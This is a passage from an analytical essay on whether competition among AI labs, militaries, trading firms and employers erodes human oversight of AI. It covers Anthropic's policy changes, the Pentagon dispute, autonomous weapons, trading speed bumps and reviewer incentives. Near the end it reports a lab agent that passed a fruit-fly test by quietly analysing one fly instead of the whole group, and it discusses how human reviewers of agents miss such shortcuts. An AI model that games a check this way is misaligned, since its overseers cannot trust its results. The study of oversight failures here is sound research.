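Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the footnote had already made the old commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were careless, but it now starts with looser ones that it will tighten if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections but made strong security against theft by foreign states a recommendation for the industry.

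Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the company wrote that this had not yet happened, so it withdrew the promise because of competition it expected.

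In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It added that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that some safeguards would be hard for any company to achieve alone, such as a security standard that the research organisation RAND considered currently impossible to meet. A company without rivals would have faced some of these problems too.

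The case supports the claim that voluntary promises are fragile when restraint becomes expensive. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Still, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

The old policy also had some of the effects supporters of voluntary norms hope for. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and eleven companies had done so by early 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on these frameworks when they wrote binding rules, so the voluntary norm worked partly by preparing the way for law.

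Anthropic then showed some restraint without a binding rule. In September 2026, its chief executive called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the heads of several rival companies agreed within hours, and suspects that a slower race would protect the companies already in front. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

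That pause covers releases but not development. Amodei (2026) announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still called a halt to development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that an American slowdown would not be enough, because making AI safe could take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. This reply assumes that alignment is hard, so it does not apply to AI that is already obedient.

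Dasdan predicts that voluntary pauses will fail or collapse quickly, and accepts that it would refute the theory if major companies verifiably paused development for at least twelve months. A pause in releases by one company does not yet meet that condition.

### Whether a treaty would bind only the scrupulous

Dasdan is no more hopeful about treaties. A government could sign one, train AI in secret and gain an advantage over the governments that complied. Dasdan considers AI development impossible to verify because it happens in software, and argues that the treaty banning biological weapons has largely failed for lack of verification even though weapons laboratories leave physical traces.

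Dasdan writes about the race to develop very advanced AI and assumes that such AI could destroy humanity, but expects the competitive pressure to continue even if AI is perfectly aligned. A rule on human oversight could face the same problem of secrecy, because an army could keep an officer at the console for inspectors to see and switch to automatic fire when a war began.

The objection does not favour the weaker remedies, however, because most of them also depend on detection. Suppose two rivals value each round at 0.6 times the one before and take three rounds to detect cheating. Under an informal understanding, permanent restraint is worth 7.5 to each rival and cheating is worth about 8.4, so they cheat. If a treaty adds a penalty of 5 when cheating is detected, cheating is worth only about 7.3, so they hold back. If cheating is never detected, it is worth more than restraint under either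 arrangement.

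## Whether armed forces remove human decisions because rivals do

If competition pushes people out of decisions anywhere, it should do so in war, where being slower can mean defeat. But two armies could race to adopt AI for years while their officers still approved every strike. Talk of a race does not show that officers are losing that role, because officials may cite rivals to get funding for projects they want anyway. Even when an army buys a weapon that chooses its own targets, rivals may not be the reason. The army may want to protect its soldiers or have a weapon that still works when communications are jammed.

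### What officials say about rivals

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for speed on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins", and asked them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

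Hegseth backed this up by requiring the department to be able to field a company's newest model within 30 days of its public release. Officials on the priority projects report monthly on how fast they deploy AI, and a new board can waive requirements not set by statute. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. One priority project develops AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

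Hegseth names no rival country, claims that the United States is ahead, and does not suggest that anyone else has removed people from decisions. The unclassified text of his memorandum does not mention human approval of strikes. The memorandum is therefore good evidence that American officials see a race to adopt AI, but weak evidence about oversight. Much of what Hegseth wants to speed up, such as buying software and sharing data, would not take decisions away from officers.

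The competition that Hegseth creates inside the department may matter more than competition with foreign rivals. Future funding is to depend mainly on measures of AI use and its effect on missions. Suppose two intelligence units sort reports with the same AI, but only one has an officer check each result. The unit without checks processes more reports and may look better, unless the measures also include the errors that the officer catches. Hegseth could fix this problem without the agreement of any foreign government.

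The memorandum's trade-off also concerns AI that may not do what its users want. Hegseth was willing to accept that risk, and obedient AI would remove it, leaving even less reason to slow down.

President Donald Trump came closer to the argument from competition on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy, while competitors used military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He gave no examples and did not conclude that Americans should neglect oversight too. The memorandum promises rigorous oversight and keeps commanders responsible for lawful use.

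But the memorandum requires only a loose human role. Military AI must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop can do that, so the definition does not require anyone to approve an action beforehand. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

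Russian and Chinese leaders have used similar language. President Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In a 2019 defence white paper, China's government described a trend towards intelligent and unmanned weapons and warned that its forces risked falling a technological generation behind. In a 2021 position paper, it also called for human control of weapons and urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI.

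Such statements fit a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both games give up restraint when they expect the others to. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, was more specific in 2016. He said the United States would not hand lethal decisions to machines, except when events happen faster than people can react. But he said it might face a competitor more willing to do so, and would then have to decide how to compete.

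### What American policy requires

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, required the weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a person to approve each target. For example, a commander might release a group of drones to attack any tank inside a ten-kilometre square for the next two hours. This may satisfy the directive even though nobody looks at the individual tanks, because the commander has judged the area, the time and the type of target.

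The directive's main safeguard was that senior officials had to review many autonomous weapons before the military developed them and again before it fielded them. Weapons that defended bases and ships against sudden attacks were exempt from this review if a person supervised them. The deputy secretary could also waive the review for urgent military need.

Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it annually after that. The order calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, but does not specify whether the phrase on human judgment should stay. A revision that dropped the phrase or exempted many more weapons from senior review would be much stronger evidence than any speech about a race. It would still not show that rivals were the reason, since Trump also complained about bureaucracy. Because the directive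 is department policy, a defence secretary can loosen it without a vote in Congress.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and the terms for military users ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

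Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was practical. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that weapons that take people out of the loop entirely might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run them and the safeguards they needed did not exist. He offered to help make the technology more reliable, and said the department had not accepted. His objection to these weapons would weaken as AI improved, but his objection to mass surveillance would not, because it rested on democratic values.

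The Pentagon's complaint was about who had the authority to decide. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon sent new contract language, which Anthropic said made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

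Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also complained about delay, saying that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. An army could reasonably find that unacceptable in battle. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, and the company could neither see nor block what the military did with Claude. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

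The dispute is weak evidence of whether the United States would remove human decisions because China had. An official who wanted an officer to approve every strike could still have refused to let a company write that rule. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote after an early court decision that control of operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

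It is stronger evidence about competition between suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, by September, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

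Anthropic lost a customer, and the government also penalised it for the limits it set. If an authority fined each of the two building suppliers 2 for keeping its manager, a supplier would gain 3 instead of 1 by removing the manager. A buyer as powerful as the Pentagon can therefore give companies a much stronger incentive to abandon restraint than competition alone would.

Courts have disagreed about whether this penalty was legal. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. In September, another court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*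 (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation. Obedient AI would address that fear, provided it obeyed the army and not the company that built it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

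### What armies do in the field

The United States is reorganising its forces around autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December, an internal memorandum had set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command will probably draw money and careers toward autonomous weapons, but its creation does not show who will approve strikes.

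Fox News reported that the American military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions. The military is describing its own conduct, and its statement could be true whether an officer spends ten seconds or an hour on each decision.

Many small attack drones in Ukraine need a radio link to a pilot, and jamming often cuts the link in the last stretch before the target. Some drones therefore carry software that steers them the rest of the way once the pilot has picked a target. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These are rough estimates from a war rather than a controlled trial, and the makers of such software have reason to advertise its success.

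A person still chooses the target in this arrangement, but can no longer call off the attack once the drone has locked on. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to arrive. If a child walks up to the target vehicle in that time, the pilot may not see the child and cannot stop the attack.

In Gaza, people reportedly spent less time on each targeting decision. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into an AI system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. At that pace, one officer could work through the whole list in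 about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The officers said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, which would be up to 3,700 people.

The sources were anonymous, but several described the same practice from direct experience. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, people kept a formal role in the decision but had very little influence on it.

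### Whether rivals are the cause

A rival's delegation does not explain the change very well in either war. Hamas had no comparable targeting system for Israel to match. The officers whom Abraham interviewed described pressure from their own commanders to produce more targets, which can arise even when the enemy uses no AI. A treaty that stopped an enemy from automating would not have relieved that pressure.

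Russian jamming gives Ukrainian units a reason to use software that can finish a drone's attack. At the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, 100 drones would hit 15 targets with a pilot in control to the end and 75 with this software. Ukraine gains those 60 extra hits whether or not Russian drones use similar software, and a Russian unit facing Ukrainian jamming has the same reason to switch.

This does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma, since neither player in one has to be copying the other. But both players must also prefer mutual restraint, and it is doubtful that Russia and Ukraine both do. Ukraine relies on drones to make up for having fewer soldiers, so it might well refuse a deal that left both sides with drones that usually miss. If Russia would accept the deal and Ukraine would not, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding rule would not make both better off.

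The argument from competition fits better where one side's speed directly endangers the other. Suppose two forces have missile launchers in range of each other, and an officer on either side needs 60 seconds to approve a strike, while software needs 5. Neither side has an advantage while both keep their officers, but a side that removes them can fire 55 seconds earlier and may destroy launchers that the other has not yet used. The other side then has a reason to remove its officers too, and if it does, both have less time to discover a false alarm.

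Experiments can isolate the effect of a rival's choice, which is hard to do with records of past wars because many other things change at the same time. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz used two survey experiments to study the American public. Respondents were significantly more willing to have the United States develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use such weapons if that would protect American troops.

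Horowitz's result supports the idea that rivalry weakens restraint, at least among voters. But it concerns support for developing weapons, and a government can develop a weapon without letting it fire unsupervised. The public also doesn't bear a commander's responsibility for an accident. People who oppose these weapons until others have them are behaving like players in a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. The effect of protecting troops on support does not depend on the enemy having autonomous weapons.

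*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a war game in which players commanded forces with many autonomous systems. The players changed how much autonomy they gave these systems partly to signal resolve. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation. One game cannot show how often this would happen, but it suggests that a government might automate a decision because doing so frightens a rival, even if it doesn't need the extra speed.

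### Why commanders keep people in the decision

Armies also have reasons to keep people in these decisions that do not depend on a treaty. The most practical reason is that automated weapons can kill their own side. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. Obedience would not have prevented these deaths, because the system misidentified the aircraft rather than acting against its users' wishes. Having operators present did not prevent them either.

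When an army shoots down its own aircraft, it bears most of the harm itself. In the earlier model of firms that remove people, *b*, the share of the harm that falls on whoever removes the person, is then close to 1. The army should want to keep a human check as long as it prevents enough mistakes. If its weapon instead misclassifies a bus in enemy territory as a troop carrier and hits it, most of the harm falls on the passengers, and *b* is much lower. Self-interest therefore protects an army's own pilots better than it protects foreign civilians, whose protection depends more on the laws of war, public opinion and officers' consciences.

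The argument for keeping people because machines are unreliable also fails once the machine makes fewer mistakes than they do. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons relies partly on this argument, as does much of the case for human checks in air defence. If an air force found that its software misidentified half as many aircraft as its operators did, it would have a reason to remove the operators even in peacetime.

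Commanders want to keep their authority too, and the fight over Anthropic's contract shows how strongly political leaders resist sharing theirs. This gives both a reason to keep themselves in charge, but not to keep subordinates who could refuse an order. Trump's memorandum protects the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals, but it does not specify how many of them must take part in each strike.

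States have shown the clearest restraint over nuclear weapons, where the minutes that automation could in theory save would matter most. The United States, Britain and France stated in 2022 that they would keep human control of every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. A 2024 statement by Biden and Xi extended a similar understanding to China. Neither statement is a treaty, and outsiders could not easily check whether a government was complying.

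Soviet leaders had shown restraint of this kind without any agreement. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how they considered a system that would retaliate automatically if an American strike killed them, but chose one called Perimeter, which left the last step to a few officers in a deep bunker. If competition pushes any state to full automation, it should have pushed the Soviet Union, which was then in an intense arms race and feared a surprise attack. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false.

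Fear of accidents is one reason countries keep people in nuclear launch decisions, because a mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it. Another is that a country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike gains little from a faster, automated decision, since it can wait for hours and still retaliate. Such a country is better off keeping a person in the decision whatever its rival does, and it loses nothing by declaring that it will do so.

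Political leaders can still weaken the written rules. The Biden administration's 2024 guidance on national security AI prohibited removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum on the subject "and associated guidance", which appears to include that prohibition, although a classified annex may contain a replacement. In December 2024, Congress adopted a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal that policy.

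AI could also strengthen the incentive to remove human decisions. If it made missile submarines easy to find, a government could no longer count on retaliating after a first strike. It would then have to choose between launching within minutes of a warning and risking the loss of its weapons, and the time an officer takes to question the warning would put those weapons at much greater risk.

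## Whether human review survives in competing firms, and what it is worth

Stock markets provide the best measurements of firms competing on machine speed. Until the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks arranged most trades, but computers now handle nearly all of them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, point out that this change made trading cheaper overall, so investors gained from it. They have less reason to welcome the race for speed that followed.

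### The race for speed in stock trading

In what economists call latency arbitrage, firms race to trade on prices that are slightly out of date. Futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, trade in Chicago, while funds that track the same index trade on other exchanges. When the futures price jumps, the funds stay too cheap for an instant, and the first firm to buy them makes an almost certain profit.

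*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examined data on these arbitrage opportunities from 2005 to 2011. Their median duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a branch of the US central bank, but they stayed just as profitable. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to react, so people were already too slow in 2005. Firms kept paying for faster equipment anyway because each had to beat the others.

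Suppose two trading firms compete for $10 million a year and split it equally if they are equally fast. Faster equipment costs $3 million a year. If neither firm buys it, each makes $5 million. If only one buys it, that firm wins all $10 million and makes $7 million after the equipment cost, while its rival makes nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms buy the equipment and make $2 million each.

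Ordinary market records show only who won a race, which makes races hard to count. Aquilina and colleagues therefore obtained nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including orders that arrived too late. The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race lasted about 80 millionths of a second, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How to Calculate How Much High-Frequency Trading Costs Investors*.

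An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 per cent of trading in these stocks. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Much of that money comes from slower traders whose offers are out of date. To cover their losses, these traders widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay for it. Ending the races would reduce this cost by an estimated 17 per cent.

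### Rules that slowed the race

Some exchanges added a short delay, called a speed bump, to incoming orders. Two Canadian exchanges did so in 2015, the American exchange IEX in 2016 and Germany's Eurex in 2019, according to Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*

Judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, explains how the American version works. News of a price change takes 185 to 341 millionths of a second to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. IEX sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of cable, which delays it by 350 millionths of a second. The delay often lets IEX's software correct an outdated price before a fast trader's order arrives.

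The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, approved this design for shares in 2016 and extended its approval in 2020. In 2025 it approved a version for options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. Citadel Securities, which handles about 30 per cent of American options trading, challenged the 2020 and 2025 decisions in court and lost both times. The second ruling, in May 2026, allowed IEX to open its options exchange later that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026).

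None of these rules needed an international agreement. The delay applies to everyone who trades on the exchange, so a firm in Singapore must send its orders through the same coil as a firm across the road.

However, few exchanges have followed, and large ones were in no hurry to add speed bumps (Jones, 2019, *Trading exchanges in no hurry to erect 'speed bumps'*). Aramian and Comerton-Forde suggest that large exchanges fear losing the fast traders, who bring in much of their revenue. In 2016 the exchange Aquis went further and banned firms that trade with their own money from taking other traders' offers. The gap between buying and selling prices on Aquis narrowed by 11 per cent, but it later lifted the ban because trades were taking longer and its customers cared more about quick execution.

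Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, give another reason. American exchanges charge only about a hundredth of a cent per share for trading, but in 2015 they earned roughly $700 million by selling fast data and space for traders' computers next to their own. In the model, an exchange that acted alone to end the race among traders for speed would win business and make a profit. Other exchanges would then copy it, and all of them would lose the income from selling speed, so they can do better by letting the race continue.

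This is also a prisoner's dilemma, but here the exchanges' cooperation harms everyone else. The race continues because the exchanges don't compete hard enough over market design. Budish, Lee and Shim think a national regulator could require a better design, or might only need to protect the first exchange that adopts one from imitators for a short period.

Speed bumps did not bring people back into trading, because a delay of 350 millionths of a second is much too short for anyone to approve an order. A rule requiring human approval would have to slow each trade by several seconds, which would give traders a much stronger reason to move to a foreign exchange. Speed bumps therefore support the case for national rules that make extra speed less valuable, but provide little evidence that such rules could restore human decisions.

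### How people stop approving what AI agents do

Some of the best data on human approval of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users who had completed about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 per cent, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*.

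But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they stepped in when something looked unusual. The figures don't show how many mistakes either group caught.

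The increase in automatic approval may also partly reflect who kept using the agent. People who disliked working with it probably stopped before their 750th session, so the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic suggests that users stop approving actions because they gradually come to trust the agent, and that some do so because they dislike the default setting. Both reasons could apply even without competition between firms.

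Convenience alone could explain much of why people let agents act without asking permission. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If the agent asked for permission every two minutes, the average user would have to answer 600 requests a week. Those requests would tire a programmer at a monopoly, or one working on a hobby, as much as one at a competing firm.

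Competition could still be an indirect cause. For instance, a programmer might turn off approvals to meet a deadline set in response to a rival's product launch. A researcher could test for this by checking whether approvals disappear faster at firms with close rivals, or soon after a rival drops its own. If better model performance were the main cause, approvals should fall mostly after better models are released. Anthropic's published figures don't include the comparison between firms.

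Anthropic concluded from the study that users gave its models less freedom than the models could handle, which suggests that competition was not yet very strong. If rivals were forcing firms to drop every check they could do without, this gap should have been small. But the study covers the early months of a new product, and firms may take years to reorganise their work around it.

Competition should remove human approval sooner in work where the customer is waiting. A builder waiting for a quote notices when a manager takes half a day to approve it, but someone who buys software next month will hardly notice that a programmer spent ten minutes on approvals today. If programmers drop approval mainly because it is a nuisance, their employer can fix this by changing the settings, without a treaty or help from its rivals.

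### Why better AI makes checking harder to pay for

Even a firm that wants its staff to check AI's work may struggle to get them to do it. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, described a "human-AI contracting paradox": as AI makes fewer mistakes, it becomes more expensive to motivate people to look for them.

Suppose a building supplier's manager will check a deal carefully only if doing so earns at least $2 on average, and careful checks catch every bad deal. If one deal in 10 is bad, a reward of $20 for each bad deal found is just enough to motivate checking, because it averages $2 per check. If the AI improves so that only one deal in 1,000 is bad, the reward has to rise a hundredfold, to $2,000.

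If the firm can pay only for real errors found, its total bill need not rise, because it pays the larger reward a hundred times less often. But this is difficult in practice, because the manager might report good deals as bad to collect the reward. At 20 deals a day, the manager would wait an average of 50 working days for a deal that is really bad. If the firm can see only whether each deal turned out well, it has to pay for every good deal, including those the AI got right by itself. The table shows the cost of each method for 1,000 deals if a bad deal loses the firm $5,000.

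| Bad deals | Reward needed | Cost if the firm pays per error found | Cost if the firm pays per good deal | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $20 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $200 | $2,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000,000 | $5,000 |

In the last row, checking is still worthwhile in principle, because $2,000 of effort prevents $5,000 of losses. But a firm that pays per good deal would have to spend $2 million to get that checking done, so it will let the AI work unchecked. According to Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, firms in this position may also delay adopting better AI, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

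Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this problem affects every payment scheme based only on the accuracy of finished work. Under a simple scheme, such as a fixed sum per correct answer, the necessary pay rises at least in proportion to the fall in the error rate. More complicated schemes might slow the increase but cannot stop it.

Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors. If the supplier slips a wrong price into one deal in 50 and pays the manager $100 for each one found, checking a deal earns the manager $2 on average, however good the AI is. Over 1,000 deals, this costs the supplier $2,000. The manager must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, so they also suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes.

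A worker may also skip checks that the employer wants, even when the AI is less accurate than the worker. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give an example in which a worker gets 75 per cent of tasks right and the AI gets 65 per cent. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so a task done by hand is worth 4.5 on average, minus the effort, while an unchecked AI answer is worth 3.1. A worker who is poor at spotting AI errors will therefore hand over the task and leave the answer unchecked when the effort of doing it by hand exceeds 1.4.

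The employer has more at stake in this example, gaining 14 from a success and losing 12 from a failure. When the worker's effort passes 1.4, the task's value to the employer suddenly drops from about 7.1 to 4.9. A worker who is good at spotting errors may check the AI's answers and produce better results than they would by hand. The worker in this model makes no error of judgement, so a warning against trusting AI too much would not help.

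Both problems can arise without competition. A monopolist would also struggle to pay for attention it cannot observe, and could also try planting errors. Competition matters more when customers bear the losses, because a supplier then gains little by paying for checks.

### How sensible trust can become a shared loss

Individual decisions to trust AI can also together create a problem for everyone. Hila describes users who care mostly about how much they produce. Because the AI's answers are fluent and usually right, these users check them less and less and take longer to notice errors. Other users keep checking important answers but fall behind once most people have stopped. Hila calls the result delegation lock-in.

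Hila's model, which is not based on data, defines the benefit of a way of working as the quality of the results divided by the effort they take, plus a bonus for working the same way as others. Suppose carefully checked work scores 96 for quality and takes two hours, while unchecked AI work scores 90 and takes one. The bonus is 20 if everyone works the same way. If everyone checks, each person gets 96/2 + 20, or 68. If only one person stops checking, that person loses the bonus but still gets 90/1, or 90.

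If everyone stops checking, however, errors spread from one person's work to the next and people get worse at spotting them. If quality then falls to 40, each person gets 40 + 20, or 60, which is less than the 68 they had when everyone checked. But a person who starts checking again alone gets only 48, so nobody wants to start first and everyone stays at 60.

This result depends on a very large fall in quality. If unchecked work still scored 50 after everyone stopped checking, each person would get 70 and be better off than before. So whether everyone is worse off without checking depends on how far errors spread and how much skill people lose.

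Hila does not expect everyone to stop checking. A minority who care about understanding their work may continue, and employers can require checks or ask staff to record where information came from. Such rules make the most difference where people rely on each other's work. A law firm can solve the problem by itself if its own lawyers all reuse the same unchecked summary, but no single firm can solve it if many firms copy one another's errors.

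### What a reviewer adds

Many laws require a person to review what an automated system decides. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies for government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected of them, and that requiring a reviewer could make a flawed system seem safe and let its makers avoid blame. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a system that relies on it.

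*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people alone did better than AI alone, and to hurt where AI alone did better.

A reviewer can lower the accuracy of a good AI's decisions by reversing correct ones. If an AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer corrects 20 mistakes but reverses 40 correct decisions, the total drops to 880. Review can still be worthwhile when some mistakes cost much more than others. A supplier might accept losing ten good deals worth $300 each to avoid one bad deal that costs $5,000.

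People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could have seen it was wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right in about 82 per cent of cases when the suggestion was correct, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

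The systems in these studies were much weaker than today's AI. Better AI makes fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch, and people outperform it on fewer tasks. But people may still be as inclined to accept a confident suggestion as they were in 2023.

Reviewing an agent's work is harder than reviewing a single answer. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the group and, by luck, got a result close enough to pass. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

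Such checks take time. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The record was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. A reviewer with 48 seconds per decision could read less than 3 per cent of it.

Passi and Singh argue that oversight works only if people know what the system can do, see what it is doing, can direct it, and can step in before the damage is done. They find that makers of agents often provide an approval button but not the information needed to use it well. A button is easier to build, and the market rewards agents that finish tasks without interruption. Competition therefore puts pressure on the makers of AI as well as on the firms that use it. The study is observational, mostly from one laboratory, so it does not show how often reviewers fail.

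Reviewers can also lose their skill at spotting errors. The lower detection rate among Polish doctors after their clinics introduced AI is one sign of this risk. A manager who checks 20 deals a day, with one bad deal in 1,000, would see only about five bad deals a year, which is not much practice. Planted errors would also help here by giving the manager more mistakes to learn from.

### Responsibility and the power to stop a system

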